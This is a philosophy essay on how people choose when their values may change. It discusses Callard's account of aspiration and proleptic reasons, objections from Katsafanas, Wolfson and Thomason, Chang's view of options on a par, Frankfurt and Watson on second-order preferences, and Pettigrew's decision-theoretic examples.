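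Callard's main example is a student in a music appreciation class. Katsafanas names her Jane and compares her with a classmate, Brad. Both want a good grade. Brad would happily get his without coming to care about music, while Jane would refuse any route to the grade that did not also help her to appreciate music. But she doesn't appreciate it yet, and she cannot explain to her own satisfaction what she hopes to get from the class. To keep listening, she uses tricks that someone who loved music would not need, such as promising herself chocolate if she will listen a little longer. In the chapter *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard (2018) describes such a student pinching herself to stay awake at the symphony, and arranging to meet a friend there so that she can't back out and see a film instead.

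### The two faces of Jane's reason

If Jane is acting rationally, she should have a reason for listening to her assigned symphonies. Decision theory starts from what a person already prefers, so it does not obviously supply one. In *Aspiration*, a review of the book, Hartman (2019) points out that another psychology course might satisfy her present desires much better.

Jane already wants a good grade and wants to impress her friends. Either desire would explain why she does her homework, but not why she would turn down an easy A that taught her nothing. If she says she listens because music is valuable in itself, she is claiming a love of music that she does not yet have. She can't simply give both answers either, because, as Callard remarks in a passage that Katsafanas quotes, someone with both reasons would be a music lover who was, strangely, taking a music appreciation class.

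Callard concludes that Jane has a single reason with two faces. She calls such reasons proleptic, meaning anticipatory. A person who acts on one knows that it is an incomplete version of a reason she hopes to grasp later. Its proximate face appeals to the person she is now. In an interview that Leiter Reports (2018) excerpted, Callard gives some slightly embarrassing examples: people the student admires are in the class, others may like her more, and she has a fantasy of a richer life that includes classical music. The distal face is tied to the person she hopes to become, who will value music for its own sake. Jane can already say that music is valuable, but she cannot yet say much more than that.

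Many people are vague about their goals without being aspirants. In an example Callard takes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, someone wants an entertaining evening but has not decided what kind. He still knows why he is finishing his work in the afternoon, since unfinished work would spoil any sort of evening. Jane's uncertainty also affects the steps she takes toward her goal. When she buys a bus pass to get to class, she doesn't fully know why she is buying it, because she doesn't fully know why she is taking the class.

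Callard also distinguishes Jane from someone who wants to be healthy and joins a gym hoping to acquire a taste for exercise. He will end up with a new preference, but he can explain the whole project by a value he already has. Callard calls this self-cultivation.

### Whether an existing desire could explain it

Williams is also the best-known defender of the view that all reasons are internal. He held that a person has a reason to do something only if she could become motivated to do it by deliberating soundly from the desires and commitments she already has. On this view, someone who doesn't care about music, and still wouldn't after thinking it through, has no reason to take the class, however good music is. Callard (2016), in *Proleptic Reasons*, argues that proleptic reasons are not internal, because learning to value something new is not a way of satisfying the values one already has.

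An obvious objection is that Jane already wants to love music, so the class does satisfy one of her desires. Callard has two answers. The first, which Katsafanas quotes, is that a present desire can explain why someone tries to satisfy it, but not why she tries to strengthen it. If Jane has a mild wish to hear some music, she can satisfy it by hearing some. The second, which Wolfson (2024) quotes in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, is that the rational basis for wanting to love music is the value of music itself. Jane can judge the value of loving music no better than she can judge the value of music, so her wish to love it rests on a value she only dimly appreciates.

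This probably does not defeat Williams. His broad idea of deliberation included using one's imagination, and he allowed that deliberation might produce new desires. Jane has an inkling that music is worthwhile and wants to know more, and sound deliberation could surely lead her from there to the class. Wolfson adds that even if Jane's appreciation of music is as weak as Callard describes, her dissatisfaction with herself for not appreciating it is already strong. Callard seems right that nobody could work out from Jane's present values exactly what she will value in the end. But an internalist can accept that, since he only needs to show that she has a reason to start and, at each later point, a reason to continue.

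### Callard's disagreement with Paul

Callard denies that Jane's change of values is a decision. Jane may well sign up at a particular moment, but Hartman notes that she has already started learning by then. Thomason (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard's "Aspiration"*, quotes Callard's description of such "let's go for it" moments as embedded in a longer journey. Sometimes there is no such moment, and a person may just notice that she has been trying for a while to be more loving and less spiteful towards someone.

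This is the basis of her criticism of Paul and Ullmann-Margalit. As John Schwenkler explains in *Aspiration*, his review of the book for The Philosophers' Magazine, both assume that a person deliberates, decides to be changed, and then changes without further effort. Dracula's offer fits that picture because the new vampire has nothing more to do after the bite, but the music class does not fit it well, since Jane could enrol, sit through every lecture and come out unchanged.

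Callard thinks that becoming a parent is more like the music class. People who are considering it fantasise about it, read about it and watch other people's children with their own future in mind, so they partly understand a parent's values before they decide. Callard agrees with Paul that nobody can comprehend beforehand the value that raising a child will have for her, but thinks that a person can start with partial appreciation and work to improve it. Someone who has a child for the sake of revelation has what she wanted as soon as she knows what parenthood is like, even if she hates it, whereas an aspiring parent who hated the first months would still need to work on appreciating parenthood.

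Callard can use the same idea to answer Paul's claim that it is not rational for people who cannot have children to grieve for the experience they have missed. Hartman reports that Callard treats the rationality of this grief as further evidence for aspiration. On her account, the grief would make sense because a woman who has spent years coming to value motherhood already has some of a mother's values when she learns that she can't have a child. She is grieving for something she has partly come to know.

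Even so, parenthood differs from a music class in ways that support Paul's argument. Wolfson observes that a babysitter can go home and a student can drop the course, but someone who finds that parenthood doesn't suit him is still a parent. Many parents also say that they changed the instant they first saw their baby, which is hard to describe as gradual, rational work. Preparation may make becoming a parent less of a leap, but people still have to decide whether to do it.

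### The problem of self-creation

If aspirants work to change their own values, they partly create the people they become. Callard considers an argument that this is impossible, which she adapts from the philosopher Galen Strawson's attack on moral responsibility. Suppose Jane comes to value music. If her new value follows from the values she had before, she has only worked out the consequences of what she already cared about and has not really changed. If it does not follow from them, it must have come from luck or outside influence, so she did not bring about the change herself.

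Supposing that Jane's old values conflicted doesn't help. Perhaps she despised classical music, then befriended a cellist and came to think that a good friend would care about the music. She could have given up either the friendship or the contempt. If she gave up the contempt because the friendship mattered more to her, her old values settled the question. If she had no reason to give up one rather than the other, the result was luck. Callard makes a similar point about Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and fighting for his country. Even if he could rationally do either, he must already have cared about both, which raises the question of how he acquired those values. Repeating the question leads back to younger and younger selves, who are less and less able to create anything.

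Approving of a value doesn't make a person hold it either. A feminist may conclude that, given her other commitments, she ought to value a certain kind of activism, and still feel no enthusiasm for it.

Callard thinks that the argument depends on a hidden assumption. Self-creation has to meet two requirements:

- Continuity: the standards that apply to one of the two selves, earlier or later, must depend on the standards that apply to the other.
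- Novelty: the later self must have at least one value that does not depend on the earlier self's values.

These conflict only if the earlier self has to set the standards for the later one. Many philosophers assume it does. Joseph Raz, for example, compares taking up a new goal to making a promise, which gives one's later self a reason to keep it. For Callard, the later self instead supplies the standard for judging the earlier one's efforts. Jane tries to live up to the music lover she will become, and regards herself as an imperfect version of that person. This connects the two selves even if the later one has new values.

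Pinching oneself at a concert is an example of how this is supposed to work. Taken alone, it is a sign of *not* appreciating music. It counts as a response to the value of music only because it is a step towards being able to listen without pinching. On Callard's account, Jane's present, partial grasp of music, not her future one, causes her to pinch herself, but the fuller grasp she is working towards determines whether pinching was a good idea. Similarly, someone learning French relies on the French she knows to attempt a sentence, but she gets it right only if a fluent speaker would say it that way.

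Philosophers often compare people revising their values to sailors who have to rebuild their boat at sea. The image, which comes from Otto Neurath, can suggest that people are stuck with roughly the values they started with. Callard replies that the sailors don't have to keep the boat's original shape. They can turn a rowboat into a trireme, one plank at a time, without reaching land.

An aspirant's later self has authority partly because her earlier self looks up to her. Callard writes that an aspirant is not as she should be "by her own reckoning", and this is why she can treat her later self as a standard. The new vampire and the reluctant father also approve of what they have become, but neither was trying to become that person, so the view does not imply that their later selves should have the last word. This limit makes the view more plausible, but it leaves out people like the father,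 who can see a change coming and do not want it.

Callard also uses aspiration to explain when people deserve credit for their characters. She discusses an investment banker, described by the philosopher Jean Hampton, who had wanted to be a clown since he was a teenager and finally left Wall Street for clown school. He had to resist his family's expectations, but he didn't have to learn what he valued, so he wasn't aspiring. According to Hartman, Callard holds that people deserve praise for a trait only to the extent that aspiration explains it. Hartman objects that someone who made herself more virtuous by following a plan based on values she already held would then deserve no praise, although most people would give her a good deal.

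### Whether ordinary reasons are enough

Katsafanas accepts that people try to acquire new values but doubts that they need a special kind of reason for it. His example is running, which he used to hate. He kept at it because he liked being outdoors, clearing his head and having a challenge, and he deliberately tried to enjoy the running itself. Over time it became easier, he discovered pleasures he had not noticed before, such as persisting despite pain, and he eventually came to love it. He had sufficient reason to run each time, and his reasons changed and multiplied as he went on.

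Callard could reply that he resembles the man who joined the gym, since he could say at the start what running would do for him. She also objects in general to explaining aspiration piece by piece. The promise of a chocolate bar explains why Jane listened to one opera, but a list of such rewards doesn't explain what she was doing all year. This objection holds for the chocolate, but it is less clear that it holds for every reason Jane has at the start.

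Katsafanas also argues that reasons often combine in ways that aren't simply additive. A good tennis player wants to win a match that he might lose, so neither beating children nor difficulty for its own sake would satisfy him. Nobody thinks this calls for a new theory of reasons, and Jane's reason might likewise be a mixture of familiar ones.

His most persuasive point is that Jane can already say that music seems valuable to her, though she doesn't know why, and that people she respects love it and she would like to understand what they hear. Ordinary accounts of action don't require people to understand their goals completely. People who quarrel with a friend often don't know many of their motives, but they still act for reasons.

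Callard might answer that wanting to understand music lovers is not the same as wanting to become one. A sociologist could find out what people get from opera and still be bored by it. But Jane can want to love music as well as to understand it, and this wish explains why she refuses the easy A. This explanation also fits Callard's answer to Strawson. When a curious person opens a history book, her curiosity explains why she reads it, but she could not have used what she already knew to deduce what she learns. In the same way, Jane's present desires can explain why she listens, while what she hears gives her something new to value. Callard is therefore probably right that Strawson's two options leave something out, but filling the gap may not require a new kind of reason.

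### How much a partial grasp explains

Wolfson objects that Callard overlooks the partial grasp that is supposed to make aspiration possible. Callard's proleptic reason combines a reason Jane fully has now, such as the grade, with one she will have only later. Neither is a partial appreciation of music. Wolfson describes a different student, who once found a piece of music moving, or who was at once baffled, put off and intrigued by it, as he was when he first heard free improvisation. When she is tired of her homework, she can remind herself of what drew her in. She can explain that she is new to music but that something about it appeals to her. Wolfson thinks this is a good reason for a beginner to have, and that she doesn't need to rely on an expert's reason.

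He finds the student in Callard's own example strange by comparison. She gets little or no pleasure from music and feels guilty about it, so her real interest seems to be self-improvement. He suggests that she cares so little about music that she might as well have taken up snail racing.

This is too harsh in one respect, because Callard does say that people "partly appreciate" values before they fully appreciate them, and she describes someone whose interest in food begins when he happens to end up among Osaka's restaurants. But she also accepts that aspirants are more preoccupied with themselves than they should be. The would-be music lover keeps checking whether she is paying attention, and someone trying to become kind may be too worried about her progress to notice the person she has just hurt. Beginners do sometimes behave this way. Still, Wolfson's student shows better than Jane does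 how a partial grasp could keep someone going, because the student already enjoys some of what she hears.

Callard contrasts Jane with a patient, who can leave medical knowledge to her doctor because she already knows that she wants to be cured. Jane's aim is to acquire an appreciation of music, so she can't leave that appreciation to her teacher. She relies on the teacher's judgment at first, and then less and less, like a child learning to ride a bicycle with someone holding on. Wolfson offers a counterexample in Paul Pena, a blind blues musician who came across the music of Tuva, in Siberia, and taught himself its throat singing and its language. Katsafanas notes that all of Callard's aspirants have models to follow, and that she never considers someone who hopes to value a thing that nobody else values. The later self would be a much vaguer standard for such a person, because she could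 not look at anyone who already resembled it.

### Failed and worthless aspirations

Jane may finish the course and find that she still doesn't care about music. Callard allows for this, saying that an aspirant cannot be sure she wants the value until she has it, and that aspirants knowingly risk disappointment. But if Jane never becomes a music lover, it is unclear whose standards apply to her year of effort. The year was simply a failure by the standards of the music lover she would have become. Yet Wolfson points out that a student who drops out may have learned that music isn't for her. A disappointed Jane could reasonably say that the class was worth trying, given what she knew when she enrolled. She would then be judging her choice by the evidence and desires she had at the time, as decision theory recommends.

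It can also be hard to know whether one is aspiring at all. Callard holds that trying to like something differs from pretending to like it. Thomason agrees, but doubts that people can easily tell the difference. Someone new to yoga may not know whether she feels relaxed or is only telling herself so, and her friends may suspect she just likes the idea of being a healthy person. Looking back doesn't always help. Thomason imagines someone who gets up early to exercise because she has no other time for it, finds she has more energy, and is surprised to realise she has become a morning person. She did things that helped her come to value something new, but she was never trying to value it.

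Callard denies that anyone can aspire to become a gangster. As Thomason explains Callard's argument, aspiration has to aim at something good, and a would-be gangster is only ambitious, because he wants only wealth or power, which he already understands. Thomason worries that this moralises the idea of value too much. She mentions Lemmy Kilmister, who wanted his group Motörhead to be "the dirtiest rock 'n' roll band in the world". The band could work for years to become louder, faster and raunchier, and could gradually understand better what they were trying to achieve. It would be odd to say that Jane can aspire to love symphonies but that the band can't aspire to this.

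A young man who joins a gang may admire its older members, imitate them, and come to care about loyalty and reputation in ways he could not have explained at first. He may later be glad that he did. If, under Callard's restriction, he wasn't aspiring, the reason must be that the life he came to value was not worth valuing, since he resembles Jane in every other respect. His later self's approval therefore isn't enough to show that he had good reason to change, and neither is his earlier self's admiration for that later self. So it matters a great deal here whether we describe an aspirant as guided by a value or by the self who will hold it, though Callard says it makes little difference, and the value has to come first. Her account then depends on some values being in fact better than others, an assumption Pettigrew thought too strong to rely on.

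### Chang's alternative

Chang also thinks that people can change themselves, but holds that they can do it in the act of choosing. Her account begins with choices in which the reasons don't favor either option overall. Suppose that having a child would make someone's life better in some ways and worse in others, and that neither life is better overall. Chang calls such options "on a par", which is different from being equally good. If the two lives were equally good, any small improvement, such as the offer of a part-time nanny, would make having the child the better option, and it might well not. It would also make sense to toss a coin, which seems an odd way to decide whether to become a parent.

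On Chang's account, when options are on a par, a person can commit herself to one of them by putting her will behind some feature of it, such as the bond between parent and child. This gives her a new reason. Her reasons had not favoured either life, but now she has most reason to have a child, and in that respect she has made herself a different person. Not everyone who has a child commits in this way. Some people drift into it because all their friends are having children, and others choose arbitrarily. These people have not transformed themselves, though later events may transform them.

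The usual objection to the idea that choosing can create reasons is that reasons would then be too easy to create. Nobody can give himself a reason to jump off a cliff simply by choosing to jump. Chang replies that ordinary reasons, which do not depend on the will, always come first, and a commitment can decide the matter only when they do not. If having a child would make someone suicidal, for example, no commitment could make it the right choice for her.

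This avoids some of Callard's difficulties. Suppose the music class and the psychology course are on a par for Jane. By committing herself to music, she can give herself most reason to take the class, even if she never learns to enjoy a symphony. Her choice doesn't depend on the approval of a later self who may never exist.

But Callard's objection to Raz also applies to Chang's view. If Jane had a reason to commit herself to music instead of psychology, her old reasons settled the choice, and if she had none, the commitment looks arbitrary. Chang can say that it isn't completely arbitrary, because Jane commits herself to something that already counts in favour of the class. That explains why committing to music makes sense, but not why she didn't commit to psychology, which had just as much in its favour. This isn't a problem for Chang, because she claims that people sometimes have to settle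 such questions themselves.

Chang's account also makes transformation very common. She says that someone who commits herself to a beach holiday over an equally attractive mountain retreat has become, to that small extent, a beach person. Emigration and parenthood can change people much more, because they may come to care about things that previously meant nothing to them. Jane's commitment gives her a reason to go to the symphony on Friday, but she will still have to pinch herself to stay awake when she gets there.

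The reluctant father could use Chang's account only if his two possible lives were on a par. Both his earlier and his later self would probably deny this, since each ranks one life above the other. Chang can reply that whether the lives are on a par depends on how good they really are, not on how either self ranks them. But then the father needs to know how good they are before he can tell whether the choice is his to settle.

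## Wishing one had different preferences

Jane, the music student, wants to love something that so far bores her. Giang, one of Pettigrew's characters, wants a more modest change. He values seriousness in his reading, work and conversations, and doesn't value frivolity at all. When his friends joke among themselves, he knows he could join in and would enjoy it, since he has a dry wit, but he thinks it would be a waste of time. Yet he wants to keep his preference for seriousness but hold it a little less strongly, and to value frivolity a little more. His friend Gail seems to have the balance right, and he feels sure that his preferences would gradually come to match hers if he spent more time with her.

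Most people would tell Giang to see more of Gail. One explanation is that he would rather have her values than his own, and that people whose values may change should follow such second-order preferences. Pettigrew calls this the Utility of Utility Solution and finds something close to it in Ullmann-Margalit's work. If it succeeds, Giang only has to ask which preferences he would prefer to have, and doesn't have to decide whether his present or his future self should prevail.

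### Two ways to follow a second-order preference

On the simpler version of the proposal, Giang should do whatever makes his first-order preferences match his second-order ones. He would prefer to have preferences like Gail's, and seeing her would give them to him, so he should see her.

The other version is a calculation. Giang takes each first-order utility function he might have and weights it by how much he wants to have it. Suppose he is deciding whether to spend his free evenings with serious books or with Gail, and that the numbers are as follows:

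| | Evenings with books | Evenings with Gail | How much he wants these preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| His present preferences | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Preferences like Gail's | 6 | 9 | 3 |

Books score 1 × 8 + 3 × 6 = 26, and Gail scores 1 × 4 + 3 × 9 = 31, so both versions favour Gail. The versions would disagree if Giang hated joking so much that he now valued evenings with Gail at −8. The evenings would then score −8 + 27 = 19, and this calculation would favour the books. The simpler version would still favour Gail, because it leaves out how much he would dislike the evenings by his present standards.

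The calculation also breaks the rule that adding a constant to someone's utilities never changes the advice. If Giang adds 10 to both numbers in the last column, his weights become 11 and 13, books score 166, Gail scores 161, and the advice reverses. The weights therefore need a zero point, which ordinary utilities lack, for it to make sense to say that he wants Gail's preferences three times as much as his own. The simpler version avoids this problem because it needs only a ranking.

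### Why second-order preferences might have authority

The best-known argument for giving second-order preferences this authority comes from Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), which compares two drug addicts, neither of whom can resist the drug. One of them hates his addiction. He wants the drug and also wants to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to move him. Frankfurt calls this last desire a second-order volition. By forming it, the addict identifies with his desire to abstain and withdraws from his desire for the drug, which is why he can say that he takes the drug against his will. The other addict may have the same two desires, but he doesn't care which one moves him.

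Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, goes further and denies that wanting something always gives a person at least a weak reason to pursue it. He thinks a desire only raises the problem of whether to identify with it or disown it. He imagines that a desire to kill his son comes over him from nowhere. Firing his pistol would satisfy the desire, but he has no reason to fire, not even a weak one that his love for his son outweighs. A desire he has disowned might still overpower him, but it would have no legitimate authority over him.

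This is convincing about murderous impulses, but Giang hasn't disowned his seriousness and wants to keep most of it. Frankfurt thinks that people identify with most of their desires by default, sometimes out of approval and sometimes in weary resignation, and Giang's taste for seriousness would easily qualify.

Giang also differs from the unwilling addict because he doesn't yet have the preference he wants. The addict already wants to abstain, and Frankfurt holds that nobody can want a desire to move him unless he already has it. Frankfurt does discuss a doctor who wants a desire he lacks. The doctor treats addicts and would like to feel their craving so that he can understand it, but he doesn't want to take the drug and might sensibly make sure that he couldn't get any. So people can want to have a preference without having any reason to act on it. Giang wants more than the doctor does,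 since he hopes to live by his new preference. Frankfurt's account gives him little help with this, because it mainly explains why someone may ignore a desire he rejects rather than why he should acquire a new one.

### When both orders change together

Giang's case is easy partly because his second-order preference will probably stay the same when his first-order preferences change. He approves of Gail's balance now and would presumably still approve of it once he shared it. The reluctant father had no such stable view. The table below gives invented numbers for a man like him, with his first-order preferences in the first two columns and his second-order preferences in the last two.

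| | Childless life | Life as a parent | Having a childless person's preferences | Having a parent's preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childless self | 6 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| Parent self | 1 | 9 | 2 | 9 |

The childless self and the parent each prefer their own life and are equally glad to have that preference. They therefore disagree about which preferences to have, as well as about having a child. If the man follows his present second-order preferences, he stays childless, and if he follows those he would have as a parent, he has the child. The weighted calculation gives the same two answers. With the childless self's weights, a childless life scores 8 × 6 + 3 × 1 = 51 and parenthood scores 8 × 2 + 3 × 9 = 43. With the parent's weights, a childless life scores 21 and parenthood scores 85.

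Pettigrew also considers someone whose second-order preferences always oppose his first-order ones. While he is childless, he wishes he wanted children, but once he is a parent, he wishes he preferred a childless life. His present second-order preferences favour having a child, but he will regret those preferences as soon as he acts on them.

The man could try to settle the matter by asking which second-order preferences he would prefer to have. But his third-order preferences may also change when he becomes a parent, in which case he would need fourth-order preferences to choose between them, and so on, perhaps forever. Pettigrew thinks that hardly anyone has preferences above the third order, so most people would run out of preferences to consult before reaching an answer.

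Frankfurt recognized a similar regress and thought a person could stop it. Suppose someone wholeheartedly wants to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work. Frankfurt thinks he doesn't need to ask whether he wants to want this, because his commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, objects that second-order volitions are themselves only desires, so adding them to a conflict only adds more competing desires. Someone might care as little about which of his second-order desires wins as the indifferent addict cares about his first-order ones. Watson argues that if a decisive commitment is only a refusal to consider any higher orders, it is arbitrary to stop there.

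Even if Frankfurt is right, he has shown only how one self can stop the regress at one time. The childless man may identify decisively with his preferences, and so may the father he becomes. Frankfurt also holds that a person can make a desire his own regardless of how he came to have it. The father's love of family life is therefore fully his, even though it began with the baby. Each self has authority over its own desires, and Frankfurt gives no way to choose between the two selves.

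Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, raises the same difficulty for theories on which people govern their own lives only if they endorse their preferences. Defenders of these theories must say when people have to endorse a preference. Frankfurt's third addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive it if it faded. If people need only endorse a preference while they have it, this addict governs his own life, which some philosophers want to deny. But if they must endorse it beforehand, many contented parents don't govern theirs. The same problem arises when we judge whether a change was welcome by asking people about it at the end.

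### Repairing a clash from either end

Pettigrew's other objection applies even to people whose second-order preferences never change. Suppose someone believes that the temperature is below 15°C but denies that it is below 30°C. To be consistent, he has to drop one of these opinions, but it could be either one. Similarly, Giang could learn to value frivolity, or he could stop wishing that he valued it and accept being serious. He could also do a little of both. Pettigrew sees no principled reason why he should always keep the second-order preference.

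Pettigrew allows that reflection can expose real faults in a person's preferences. Someone might discover that she prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. But if her preferences have no such fault, he asks whether she should judge the supposed improvement by her old values or her new ones. In a 2021 review, David Strohmaier suggests that readers may think higher-order utilities deserve more than the book's three pages, and defenders of the proposal have more to say.

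Those who give second-order preferences priority could begin with the unwilling addict, who surely shouldn't solve his problem by ceasing to mind his addiction. But addiction is harmful, and that may be the only reason he should keep minding it. A harmless desire makes a better test. A man who loves dancing might wish he didn't, because he grew up among people who despised men who danced. He could reasonably decide to get rid of the wish and keep dancing. Frankfurt might reply that the man has never really identified with the wish. That may be true, but then a second-order preference can be as alien to someone as a first-order one, so being second-order doesn't by itself give a preference priority.

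Watson offers Giang a better defence by distinguishing what people want from what they value. In Watson's sense, a person's values are the aims and principles he would put forward, when calm and honest, as making up a good and defensible life. Someone may feel a strong aversion to divorce because of his upbringing, for example, while seeing no justification for staying married. Watson thinks people usually start by asking which action is most worthwhile, and only rarely by asking which of their desires they would like to act on. Once someone has judged that an action is best, the considerations behind that judgment also give him a reason to want to be moved by the desire to do it, so his second-order preference gets its authority from the judgment.

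On this account, Giang should follow his wish if he thinks a life with some frivolity would be better, but he has much less reason to do so if he merely envies Gail's popularity. The dancer can drop his wish because he has never judged dancing worthless. This seems the right way to tell which second-order preferences one should follow. But it doesn't help the reluctant father, because his judgments about what makes a good life changed along with his desires.

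Pettigrew agrees that the proposal gives the right answer for Giang, and he tries to keep what is right about it in the approach he prefers, a weighted average of selves.

### Whether a change of values could be learning

If people's values rest on judgments about what is worthwhile, a later judgment might be better than an earlier one. Pettigrew calls this the One True Utility Solution, and says that the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood defends something like it. It assumes a single correct utility function, although nobody can be sure what it is. How much a person values an outcome is her best estimate of its true value, meaning its expected value given her confidence in each hypothesis about the correct utilities. On this view, when Blandine gave up music for physics, she became less confident that playing in a band is objectively valuable and more confident that studying particle physics is.

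Treating values as opinions helps because philosophers already have a theory of how people should treat their own future opinions. The Reflection Principle, which Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984, requires a person's present confidence in a claim to equal the average of the levels of confidence she might have later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she thinks she is equally likely to be 60% or 70% confident tomorrow that it will rain on Saturday, she should be 65% confident today. She should defer to her later opinions because she will normally have more information by then.

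Pettigrew applies this to Effie, who is 20 and deciding whether to join the army. She is indifferent now, but she has seen how people's values develop in their twenties, and she knows that by 30 she will either value a military career very highly or hardly value it at all. She thinks the two outcomes are equally likely and that enlisting won't affect which one happens. Pettigrew considers two hypotheses about the correct utilities. A soldier's life is worth 9 on one and 1 on the other, while civilian life is worth 5 on both. At 20 Effie is 50% confident in each hypothesis, and at 30 she will be 90% confident in one of them.

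| | Confidence that a soldier's life is worth 9 | Value of enlisting | Value of not enlisting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effie at 20 | 50% | 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1 = 5 | 5 |
| Effie at 30, if she admires soldiering | 90% | 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2 | 5 |
| Effie at 30, if she doesn't | 10% | 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8 | 5 |

The two later values of enlisting average 5, which is what Effie thinks enlisting is worth now. She therefore doesn't have to choose between her present and future values, since the two options tie whichever she uses. Pettigrew's 2018 manuscript gives not enlisting a value of 1.8 for the self who admires soldiering and 8.2 for the one who doesn't, which contradicts its assumption that civilian life is worth 5 on both hypotheses. The mistake doesn't affect his conclusion, because 1.8 and 8.2 also average 5, but it makes each later self's preference look twice as strong as it is.

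Pettigrew proves that the result holds, whatever the numbers, for anyone who satisfies the Reflection Principle and treats what is valuable as independent of how the world will turn out. Such a person weights her valuations by her confidence, so if her present confidence is the average of her possible later levels, her present valuation must be the average of her possible later valuations.

If Effie expects to learn what a military career is worth, she also has a reason to wait. At 30 she could enlist, which would be worth 8.2, if she had come to admire soldiering, and otherwise stay a civilian, which would be worth 5. The average is 6.6, compared with 5 if she decides now, although waiting ten years would have drawbacks of its own. If she expected her tastes merely to drift, she would gain nothing by waiting, because both careers would still be worth 5 by her present standards.

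### When a foreseen change is not learning

Effie doesn't know which way her opinion will move, so she can consistently expect to learn something while keeping her current opinion. But she can't consistently hold an opinion that she expects to learn is wrong. Suppose she were certain that at 30 she would be 90% confident that a soldier's life is worth 9. If she expected to reach that opinion by learning, she should already be 90% confident today and value enlisting at 8.2. If she stays at 50%, either she is ignoring evidence or she doesn't trust the process that will change her mind.

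The same reasoning applies to the man in the earlier table, who would approve of parenthood if he had a child and of childlessness if he didn't. Suppose he now thinks it 50% likely that parenthood is the better life, but knows he would be 90% confident of this as a parent and only 10% confident if he stayed childless. His choice can't affect which life is objectively better, so his present confidence should be the same whichever option he is considering, and it can't equal both 90% and 10%. At least one of his future selves must therefore form its opinion partly through something other than learning, such as love for a particular child or a wish to be content with the life he has. He may still learn a great deal about family life as a parent, but if learning fully explained his new confidence, there would have to be some chance that having a child would lower his opinion of parenthood.

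Sometimes a person has good reason to distrust the process that will change their opinions, as in Pettigrew's example of magic mushrooms. Pettigrew therefore considers a weaker principle, which requires people to defer only to later opinions that are rational and that they will reach rationally.

Even the weaker principle is too strong. Pettigrew imagines studying complicated evidence about whether the stock market will crash, where any level of confidence between 44% and 47% would be reasonable. He is 45% confident now and knows that he will drift up to 46% over the next two hours without learning anything new. The principle would require him to move to 46% immediately, but staying at 45% doesn't seem wrong.

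Values can drift in the same way. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Franklin, can give a tenth of his pension to either health or educational charities. He now prefers health, but he has watched his relatives and acquaintances come to favour education as they aged, and he expects to do the same. He thinks both rankings are reasonable. The change he foresees would not come from learning something new or from a decline in his judgment, and he has no duty to adopt his later opinion early.

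He shouldn't ignore it either. Pettigrew thinks he should treat it as evidence, with its strength depending on how good a guide his later self is to the truth. Pettigrew illustrates this with an example from Michael Titelbaum and Matthew Kopec. Ten people in a room reason about the same evidence. Each time, nine reach the right answer and one reaches the wrong one, and everyone is wrong equally often. One of them concludes that a claim is true, so she is 90% confident of it, and then finds that another person, picked at random, disagrees.

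- If she is right, only one of the other nine disagrees with her, so the probability that she is right and meets a dissenter is 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1.
- If she is wrong, all nine disagree with her, so the probability that she is wrong and meets a dissenter is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1.

These are equal, so her confidence should fall to 50%. If the other person had agreed with her, she could have been certain. Franklin should likewise consider how much people's judgment about charities improves with age, adjust his opinion accordingly, and then act on it. Pettigrew argues that Franklin's later self would have no grounds for complaint, because both selves are trying to find out the same thing and Franklin has taken the later view into account. If there were no correct values to find, the later self could fairly complain that Franklin had imposed his own.

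The approach therefore works if there is one correct utility function, but this is a strong assumption. Pettigrew accepts that some things are objectively better than others, since the destruction of the world is plainly worse than a scratched finger. But a single correct utility function would also have to settle whether a life among books is better than a life spent in nature, and by exactly how much. Few people who believe in objective values think those values are that precise.

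Some changes of value are plausibly improvements. Burri's (2022) *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* describes Fernanda, who would like to spend a tenth of her retirement savings on quirky portraits but knows that once she retires she will prefer to give the money to charity. Burri thinks it at least reasonable to hold that Fernanda's later values are morally better and should count for more.

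If Fernanda agrees with Burri, she already believes that giving to charity is better but doesn't yet care about it enough, much as Jane believed that music was valuable before she could enjoy it. The One True Utility Solution can't describe either of them, because it treats what someone values as just her opinion about what is valuable. It can't describe Giang either. If placing no value on frivolity were the same as believing that frivolity is worthless, he would be wishing for a belief that he thinks is false. It is more natural to suppose that he suspects frivolity is worth something but can't yet bring himself to care about it.

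## A career that will change one's values

Franklin could treat his later opinion about charities as evidence because he assumed that one ranking of them was correct. Aneri, Pettigrew's most frequent example, has to choose without that assumption. She has offers to train as a police officer and to work as a conservation officer for her local council. She currently values conformity a little more than directing her own work. Conservation would suit her well because she would mostly follow protocols drawn up by committees but still have some freedom. Police work would give her very little freedom, and she would find it frustrating if her values stayed the same. But people's values tend to adapt to their jobs, as psychologists have found with police recruits, and Aneri expects that police training would make her value conformity much more.

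Pettigrew illustrates her choice with these utilities:

| | Police work | Conservation work |
|---|---|---|
| Aneri now | 3 | 5 |
| Aneri later, if she goes into conservation | 3 | 5 |
| Aneri later, if she joins the police | 10 | 1 |

### Counting what satisfies each self at the time

Aneri could add up how satisfied she would be at each moment of her life, judging each moment by the values she would have then. Each of her selves would count equally, but only in judging its own part of her life. Pettigrew calls this the Unchanging Utility Solution. On this view, a change of values is like his example of choosing between sorbet and chocolate for Friday.

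On this view Aneri should join the police. Apart from a frustrating spell of training, she would spend her career doing work she valued at 10, whereas in conservation she would never get above 5. Her present low opinion of police work hardly matters, because she would lose it by the time she was doing the job. The same reasoning would apply if the job made her value something she now finds repugnant, such as intimidating people, as long as she ended up better satisfied. Her present objection to intimidation would give her almost no reason to avoid becoming someone who enjoys it. For this reason, Pettigrew thinks the view makes it too easy to abandon one's values.

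Letting only her present self decide would be the opposite mistake. She would choose conservation no matter how much more she would value her life as an officer, and she could never outgrow any of her values unless doing so served her current ones. Pettigrew wants a rule that lets her weigh both her present and her future values.

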